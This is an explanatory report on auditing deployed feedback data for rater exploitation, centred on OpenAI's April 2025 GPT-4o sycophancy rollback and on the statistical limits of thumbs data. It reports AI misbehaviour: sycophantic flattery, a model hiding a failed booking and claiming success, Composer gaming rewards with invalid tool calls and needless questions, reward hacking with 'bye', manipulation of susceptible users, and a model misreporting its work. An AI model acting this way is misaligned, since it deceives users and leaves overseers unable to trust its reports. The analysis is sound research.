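# Observational audits of deployed feedback data for signs of rater exploitation

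## User feedback as a training signal, and what it means to exploit it

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI collect users' reactions. Some reactions are explicit, such as a click on a thumbs-up button or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Others are implicit, such as a programmer keeping a line of code that the assistant suggested or a user coming back the next day. Companies use this deployed feedback to help train the next version of the model and to help decide whether to release that version to everyone.

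Both uses assume that people approve of answers that serve them, which is mostly true. But a model can also win approval with flattery or with errors that the user does not notice, and training that rewards approval will strengthen those habits along with the useful ones. Rater exploitation occurs when a model gains approval through features of its answers that raise ratings without serving the rater. In an observational audit, the auditor looks for signs of exploitation in data from a deployed system, without having assigned which users saw which answers.

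### The reactions that companies record

When a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company usually collects the conversation along with the rating. For Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback. Removing that link protects privacy but makes it hard to find out later how the advice turned out for that person. ChatGPT users who have opted out of training can still send thumbs feedback.

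Users rarely give explicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Implicit feedback is much more common. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), an account of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists hearts, thumbs and written comments as explicit signals, and whether the user writes again within ten minutes as an implicit one.

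Programming tools produce such data continuously. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company learns from the suggestions users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, the company also tracks whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

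Return visits take longest to observe. OpenAI reports in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes a return as a sign that the product is useful. Han and colleagues used similar reasoning when they chose hearts as their signal. Among new Meta AI users, a rate of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is weaker support than it may look, because people also return to company that flatters them, so return visits cannot confirm that hearts measure usefulness rather than approval.

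### From reactions to rewards

The classic raw material for training is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. A reward model, also called a preference model, learns from many such pairs to give any response a score. Nie and colleagues use the standard Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

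P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for a choice, so if people choose some responses for their accuracy and others for their compliments, both accuracy and compliments will raise the score.

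A user who gives a thumbs up or down rates only the response on the screen. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the company therefore generally gets no comparison with another response to the same prompt. One remedy is to predict the reaction itself. Han and colleagues took a million responses, 100,000 of which had received a heart, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a response would receive one. They then used that probability as the reward.

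In reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Companies seldom rely on one score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations behind ChatGPT's rewards, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, using reward models trained on annotator data, and then added hearts at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

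A user's reaction can also serve directly as the reward, without a reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example from Cursor's Tab, in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model maximizes it by showing a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. Cursor can also release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, each trained on reactions to the previous one.

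Users' follow-up messages also carry information. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train on these messages without ratings. Suppose a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The method computes the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once from the preceding conversation alone and once with the complaint added. Training then discourages the tokens that the complaint made less likely and reinforces those it made more likely. After training on 14,000 logged conversations, the four small models the researchers tested improved on most benchmarks. The researchers also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method raises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. If that reward favours agreement, the model would presumably learn to agree.

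### The same metrics choose the release

To decide whether a new version is better, a company usually runs an A/B test, which assigns live users at random to two versions of a product and compares the metrics. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. They measured success by engagement, both its breadth (how regularly people used the product) and its depth (how much people used it, among those who used it at all). The strongest versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

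Reward models can also screen chatbot versions before the test. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average score from their heart classifier and the change in hearts that live users later gave. They conclude that the company could hold back a version predicted to lose hearts, but advise doing so only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

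Training on approval makes a trait that attracts approval more common, and a test that counts approval then favours the version with more of that trait. The test therefore misses the same problem as the training, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a flattering update that A/B testers had liked. Some companies have changed what they count. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on the acceptance rate of its Copilot coding assistant could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company now also counts the accepted characters that remain in the code.

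### Approval that a model has not earned

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan in which the rent alone exceeds any plausible income. The assistant calls the plan inspired, and the user clicks thumbs-up. Something close to this has happened. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". The click reflects a genuine preference if the user would still approve after learning the relevant facts and consequences. If the user already knew about the rent and wanted encouragement before a practice pitch, the approval would survive. If the user was about to sign a lease, it probably would not, and the praise exploited the rater. The stored record is the same in both cases, so feedback alone rarely shows whether the rater was exploited.

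Praise for the plan is also sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Sycophancy overlaps with rater exploitation but is not the same thing, since flattery that irritates users and gets a thumbs-down is sycophantic but does not exploit their ratings.

A model can exploit user feedback without intending to. Han and colleagues report an unusually clear example. Users tended to leave a heart when they ended a conversation, so in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The classifier learned this association, and the chatbot was then trained on the classifier's scores. In the version that weighted hearts most heavily, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye while the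 user typed gibberish. Hearts rose by 28%, from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 per million responses, while the average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model gains reward through a flaw in how the reward is measured. It is unclear how much of the 28% came from such a flaw, because the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which some users may simply like.

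A model can get approval it hasn't earned in at least three ways: by agreeing with users, by hiding faults, and by avoiding situations that draw bad ratings. Williams and colleagues produced all three in one set of simulations, where they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

When simulated users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, the model learned to endorse those opinions, however extreme. Nie and colleagues describe a milder form of this agreement in a live product. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so models that predict thumbs ratings learn to score flattery highly.

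In one case, a simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Mentioning the error tended to bring a bad rating, so the model learned to hide the failure and report that the booking had succeeded.

*Avoidance.* In the same booking task, the model sometimes cast doubt on the trip itself, since a user who gives up on a booking never encounters the error. Composer also avoided negative reward in actual use. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so escaped the negative reward. Later it began to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues noticed through monitoring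 that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

At Meta, by contrast, user feedback discouraged clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model trained to predict these reactions learns to prefer long answers over questions. A change in how often a model asks questions is therefore not a sign of exploitation by itself. An auditor also has to know how the company turned reactions into rewards.

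### Audits and controlled experiments

Williams and colleagues could call the booking report a lie because they had built the booking failure into the task. Controlled experiments have this advantage because the researcher decides who meets which condition and usually knows the correct answer. But the setup was less realistic than a real product, since the users were language models with scripted weaknesses and nothing at stake. The study shows that rewarding approval can be enough to produce deception, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in products.

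An observational audit can cover far more people than a laboratory study, and they are real users with their own money, code and relationships at stake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so a laboratory study with a few hundred participants could easily miss it. Scale also matters because a model may exploit only some users. In the simulations of Williams and colleagues, the model learned to manipulate susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the population, and behaved properly with the rest.

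Audits usually lack an assigned comparison group and known correct answers. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. The researchers leave two explanations open: users' short-term approval may conflict with their longer-term interests, or users may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgment. The users who give ratings, and the conversations they choose to rate, may also differ from the rest.

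*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), from OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, combines an observational analysis with a randomised trial. The automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions showed that emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare and concentrated in a small group. The trial, with nearly 1,000 people over four weeks, was designed to find out how particular product features affect users. An A/B test falls between these designs because it randomly assigns real users to different versions. When it counts only thumbs and visits, it can establish that one version wins more approval but not whether that version deserves it.

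Companies publish little of their thumbs data, so outside auditors often turn to public collections of preference pairs. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons in which 115 annotators judged responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Only Arena's voters resemble the users of a product, and even they rarely bear the consequences of the answer they choose. Auditors need to know what these records, and the fuller logs that companies keep, can establish about whether a model's answers deserved the approval they received.

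## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it four days later because it flattered users. This is probably the best-documented case of a company trusting approval that its model had not earned, but OpenAI has published neither the thumbs data it trained on nor the results of its tests. Outsiders rely mainly on the company's two post-mortems (accounts of what went wrong) and on what employees later told reporters. The post-mortems can draw on internal records that no outside auditor sees, but readers have to work out which statements are based on measurements and which are guesses.

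### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. Users complained right away. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust. OpenAI lists effects beyond flattery, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

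By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, attributing the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". A longer post-mortem followed on May 2.

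### The new reward

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single model. The April update included changes to the use of user feedback, to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and to the freshness of the training data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

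Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a flattering sentence costs a response 1 point on the primary reward and earns it 2 points on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the sentence changes the total reward by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

When the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, the sentence loses 0.1 points, so training discourages it. At 0.4, it gains 0.2 points, so training encourages it. Adding a reward that flattery doesn't affect can also make training encourage the sentence. If the thumbs reward stays at 0.3 and this third reward takes 0.2 of the primary reward's weight, the sentence gains 0.1 points.

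This fits OpenAI's statement that changes that looked good individually did harm in combination. But the company did not disclose how it weighted its reward signals or explain how fresher data or memory would weaken a reward. It was especially cautious about memory, saying it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The two posts also leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary way it teaches its models. In the second, it says the update "introduced" a reward based on that feedback. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used thumbs data this way before, even though it had collected the data for a couple of years. OpenAI's two statements could both be true if earlier versions used the data more indirectly. In that case, the version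 OpenAI restored had also learned from thumbs data, and comparing it with the update would understate the influence of user approval.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users, not on users hoping for praise. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

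None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, by comparison, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

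Experts at OpenAI also spend time talking with each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the new version felt slightly off. According to the post-mortem, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. But three employees told them that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the team raised the problem in conversation but not in a formal test report. Still, the employees' account suggests that some people at the company had correctly identified the fault.

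OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the update, and the company A/B tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on a small share of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH on the strength of these metrics, despite the misgivings of a few experts. A week later, it called this decision "the wrong call".

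### Why the favourable test made things worse

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks both to train HH and to evaluate it in the A/B test, so the test had the same blind spot as the training. The good result was therefore weak evidence that HH was better for users, but OpenAI gave it more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

Choosing among several candidates adds to the problem. If some versions gain approval by being useful and others partly by flattering users, the version with the most approval will often be both very useful and very flattering. Averages also hide rare harm, so a version that pleases most users a little but badly misleads one in a thousand can still easily get the highest score.

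It is harder to explain why A/B testers liked a model that so many people then mocked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, and those people may have had different tastes from the testers. In a question-and-answer session summarised by VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said some users found the update's outgoing, emoji-rich manner creative and even inspiring. Another possible reason is that testers saw only their own conversations, while users later saw screenshots of other people's. Someone whose business idea ChatGPT calls brilliant may be pleased, then change their mind on learning that it says the same about excrement on a stick. If approval fell for this reason, the earlier approval was not a genuine preference, but OpenAI has not reported whether the people who complained had earlier clicked thumbs-up.

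Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argued that the episode was much more than a problem of training methods. The launch decision supports this view, because the same model, trained with the same reward, would have harmed few people if the company had given more weight to its testers' doubts.

### What OpenAI observed and what it inferred

Several of OpenAI's statements concern things it could observe directly. It wrote the training recipe, so it knows that it added a thumbs reward. It also knows that the A/B metrics were favourable, and four employees later gave reporters the same account. It saw the model's behaviour change, as did the users who posted screenshots, but it published no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update. Its admissions that it had no launch test for sycophancy and overrode its own testers are also credible because they embarrass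 the company.

The claim that the thumbs data caused the shift is an inference. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift", but it reports no experiment that isolated any of the changes. The inference is plausible because similar rewards have changed how other models behave. Williams and colleagues produced flattery by training on simulated thumbs feedback, and Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye from real users' heart reactions. Neither result shows that the thumbs data had such an effect on GPT-4o.

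OpenAI could run a better test by retraining the April model without the thumbs reward, keeping everything else the same, and giving both versions the same prompts. If the sycophancy largely disappeared, the thumbs reward was necessary for it, given the other changes. This result would not measure how much of the sycophancy the reward caused. Suppose the old model flatters users in 10% of test conversations and the updated model in 30%, and leaving out any one of three changes lowers the rate to 12%. Each change would then appear to account for 18 of the 20 added percentage points, and the three shares would total 54. To see how the changes combine, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight possible combinations, and preferably repeat each run, because chance also affects training.

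OpenAI could help show what was wrong with the thumbs reward by training one more version of the model, with that reward replaced by a signal of equal weight unrelated to flattery. If this version still became sycophantic, the problem was the weakening of the primary reward. If sycophancy appeared only with real thumbs data, the model was learning it from users' clicks.

The rollback is a poor experiment of this kind because it removed every change at once, so any improvement could be due to any of them. It also came a day after OpenAI had altered the system prompt. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the prompt may have been one of the causes.

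Post-mortems also cover only failures that somebody noticed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant, VentureBeat reports. A model that praised people more skilfully might have won the same A/B test and stayed in use. The April incident therefore cannot show how common such failures are, and those that become public are probably cruder than the rest.

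### What later disclosures added

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that several teams examined what had gone into HH on the Monday of the rollback and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is a firmer causal claim than any in OpenAI's posts. But the article does not describe how the teams reached their conclusion, and a diagnosis made under such time pressure may have been only an informed judgment.

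The same article suggests that the problem predated the April update. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it publicly described as having "more balanced" behaviour. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had also begun to receive puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can at most have worsened flattery that was already present in March, as the word "amplifying" in the post-mortem implies.

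Legal action may eventually reveal more. Seven suits filed in California on November 6, 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic, according to the Japanese incident register Remember Who Did What, which cites the Associated Press. The allegation seems to be about the model's original release in 2024, so it has little bearing on the April update, and no court has tested it yet. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. The retention records could be especially useful to an auditor because they might show how much HH increased daily return visits, and for which users.

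### Outside tests

HH was fully available for only about three days, so outsiders had little time to test it. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It said she might be one in some metaphorical sense but that no evidence supported it literally. One reply cannot show how far the rollback reduced the flattery. The developer Tim Duffy built a small benchmark, syco-bench, to compare models more systematically. Steven Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, thought the lack of a sycophancy test was only part of the problem. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he asked what such a test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and whether the restored version was any better. Later figures suggest that some sycophancy remained. In OpenAI's targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with under 6% for its successor GPT-5, according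 to *Egy korszak véget ér* by the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.

Many outside testers reach the model through the API, which lets software send it prompts directly, because this is easier to automate than the ChatGPT website. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both routes, with a language model playing the user in 14 risky or exploratory scenarios, and rated the intensity of the model's flattery on a scale up to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, whereas GPT-5 scored almost the same in both, at 0.77 and 0.78. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) objects that the earlier study reported no statistical test of the difference. If the gap is real, an API test would have overstated GPT-4o's flattery in the product people used. An API test could also have missed the April change, since OpenAI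 described that change as an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They tracked the share of posts on each topic and fitted a trend line whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major model releases. The shares of posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist and about emotional attachment to it both began to rise at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, eleven months before the sycophantic update. They also designed a monitoring method that raises an alert when a topic grows significantly, and found that it could have detected this rise by October 2024.

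People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and attachment to a chatbot does not prove that it flatters. The fitted line could bend only at releases, so the method would also attribute to GPT-4o a rise in the same weeks that had another cause, and Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. Their timing still agrees with the evidence about GG, since people were forming emotional ties to ChatGPT well before OpenAI added the April reward.

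The forum also shows how hard it is to interpret users' approval after the fact. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints about the change made up 27% of the forum's posts in the following week, and at least 30% of those complaints involved emotional engagement. Some of these users may have lost a companion that really helped them, and others may have missed the validation, but their complaints look much the same.

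### Changes at OpenAI and the cases of 2026

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. But commercial pressure continued, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer new version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

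The closest published parallel from 2026 is a cancelled release rather than the rollback of a flattering model. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the reasons published by the Wall Street Journal: the model was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A model can win ratings it hasn't earned by misreporting its work, but nothing published so far connects this fault to user feedback. The decision does show that a regression in honesty could now stop a launch at OpenAI, as the company had promised.

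OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a much better post-mortem of a stranger incident, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the word was roughly 78 times as frequent in those responses as in others.

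OpenAI then compared responses to the same training task with and without the creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour responses with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, the words also increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, which suggests that the behaviour had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. These comparisons were observational. Responses with creature words may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness instead. But OpenAI did show that the suspected reward favoured the unwanted behaviour, whereas its 2025 post-mortem never showed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favoured flattery.

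OpenAI could run a similar comparison on the April update without training a new model. It could take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one more flattering than the other, and check which one the thumbs reward scored higher. Labelling the pairs is the main difficulty. A word search finds every mention of goblins, but someone has to judge case by case whether the user deserved the praise.

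## Why feedback data alone rarely separates exploitation from preference

An auditor with every thumbs click ChatGPT received in April 2025, along with the conversations, would still struggle to work out how much of the approval GPT-4o had earned. More clicks would not help much. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates two sources of uncertainty. Statistical imprecision comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem remains even in an infinite sample, because different states of the world would produce the same data, and only better data or further assumptions can reduce it.

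### What goes into a rating

A simple model shows where the problem comes from. Suppose a user's reaction to an answer is the sum of three parts:

reaction = V + T + E

V is how much the answer helps the user. T is how well it suits tastes the user would stand by, such as a liking for short answers or a warm tone. E is the extra approval the answer gains because the user lacks some relevant fact, as when the user wrongly believes a compliment or has not found a bug. The user is satisfied if V + T + E is positive. The approval is a genuine preference if V + T is positive, and it comes from rater exploitation if V + T + E is positive only because of E.

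The company's log shows only whether the total was positive, and only for users who chose to click. That choice may itself depend on V, T and E. If T is zero, a helpful answer with V = 2 and E = 0 gets the same thumbs-up as a harmful one with V = −1 and E = 3.

Transcripts narrow the possibilities somewhat, but they rarely show what the user already knew. In the business plan example, an auditor can learn more by looking up local rents, but that information comes from outside the log.

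### Three worlds with the same data

Suppose a company collects 100,000 conversations in which the assistant agreed with the user and 100,000 in which it corrected the user. The agreeable answers received 1,680 thumbs-up and 420 thumbs-down, so 80% of their ratings were positive. The corrections received 630 thumbs-up and 420 thumbs-down, so 60% were positive. Assume for now that the users and their questions are similar in both groups. At least three situations could have produced these numbers.

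In World 1, the users who click are typical of all users, and their clicks reflect genuine preferences. Fully informed users would still approve of 80% of the agreeable answers and 60% of the corrective ones, so the company has some reason to let the assistant agree more often.

In World 2, the users who click are again typical, but the agreeable answers misled many of them. Informed users would endorse only 50% of the agreeable answers but still 60% of the corrective ones. At least three in eight thumbs-up clicks on agreeable answers are then exploited, and the company should want less agreement.

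In World 3, nobody is misled, and 70% of users are satisfied with each kind of answer, but satisfied users are more likely to rate an agreeable answer than a corrective one. After an agreeable answer, 2.4% of satisfied users and 1.4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, which gives 70,000 × 0.024 = 1,680 thumbs-up and 30,000 × 0.014 = 420 thumbs-down. After a corrective answer, the rates are 0.9% and 1.4%, which gives 630 thumbs-up and 420 thumbs-down. In this world, the gap in ratings is no reason to change the assistant.

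With 200 million conversations, every count would be a thousand times larger, but the percentages would not change. The click rates in World 3 are plausible, since whether users react can depend heavily on the kind of message. Meta's users, for example, tended to leave hearts when they said goodbye and to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question.

### What the silent users could change

Most users never click, and their silence alone leaves a great deal open. Suppose users rate 2% of conversations and 80% of those ratings are positive. Then

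true approval rate = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × (approval rate in unrated conversations)

The log does not show whether users who left no rating were satisfied. The true satisfaction rate is 1.6% if none of them were and 99.6% if all of them were. The gap between these bounds is 98 percentage points, which equals the share of conversations without a rating, so adding more conversations at the same rating rate does not narrow it.

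*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the data are compatible with more than one value of it. According to the same textbook, Cochran considered worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they were often very wide. Analysts more commonly assume that data are missing at random, which here means that silent users are as satisfied as those who click. That assumption reduces the range to a single figure, 80%. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible for passively observed data, and it fails badly in World 3.

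No company could base a decision on a range from 1.6% to 99.6%. Still, the range is a useful starting point, because any narrower figure must come from an assumption. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how far each narrows the bounds. An auditor might start with click rates. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to click as satisfied ones, and 80% of ratings are positive, then

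true approval rate = 0.8k / (0.8k + 0.2)

With k = 1, the answer is 80%. An auditor who assumes only that k is between one third and three gets a range of 57% to 92%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

All these figures depend on taking each click at face value. If some of the thumbs-up clicks might result from exploitation, the lower bound for genuine preference falls from 1.6% to zero. If some users reject corrections that they would later be glad of, the upper bound rises to 100%. So without an assumption about how clicks relate to informed approval, the ratings place no limits on genuine preference.

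Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how well statistical methods can correct for users who give no feedback. They used a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4 and counted about 62% of them as good. Then they simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to click when dissatisfied as when satisfied. The plain average of the clicks put the share of good answers at 26%. Grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its true size raised the estimate only to 36%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 40% that excluded the actual 62%.

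A more flexible model that allowed for different click rates did no better, because the log contained too little data to estimate its unknowns. For each topic, the log records two numbers, how many users clicked and how many of those clicks were positive. The model has three unknowns: the quality of the answers, and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. When the researchers supplied rough values for the click rates, the estimate rose to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%.

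They suggest that a company can read these values off its own feedback dashboard, but this is doubtful because a dashboard shows the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which depends on both how many users are dissatisfied and how readily users click. The value supplied for satisfied users, 7%, also matched the average in the simulation, and a real auditor could not count on having such an accurate value. The simulated users always clicked honestly and correctly, so the exercise addressed selection into feedback but not exploitation.

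Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a deployed system where the raw ratings implied 34% quality and the corrected figure was 83%. The higher figure also appears to be an estimate. The example shows how much the treatment of silent users can matter, but it is weaker evidence of how good the system was.

### Differences between topics and between users

In the three worlds, similar users asked similar questions. In a real product, people write their own prompts and rate the answers, so their questions, the answers they see and how they rate are all connected.

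Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers they rate about creative writing and 50% of those about taxes, whether or not the assistant agrees with them. Suppose also that creative writing makes up 75% of the rated agreeable answers and 25% of the rated corrective ones, and taxes make up the rest. Agreeable answers then get 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% thumbs-up, and corrective answers get 60%. The 20-point gap appears again, although agreement has no effect on anyone's rating.

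An auditor can control for topic by comparing answers within each topic. Sharma and colleagues compared thumbs ratings of Claude's conversations and found consistent patterns across all domains, so topic alone probably doesn't explain why users rated potentially distorting conversations above the baseline. Differences between users are harder to control for because the log may not record them.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the detail. In the ratings, jargon then appears to please people, and a company that acted on this would annoy its other users. The paper lists conditions that are sufficient, though not strictly necessary, for such comparisons to have a causal meaning. No unrecorded trait may affect both what people see and how they rate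 it, and every kind of user must have some chance of seeing every kind of answer. Ordinary feedback data can easily violate both conditions.

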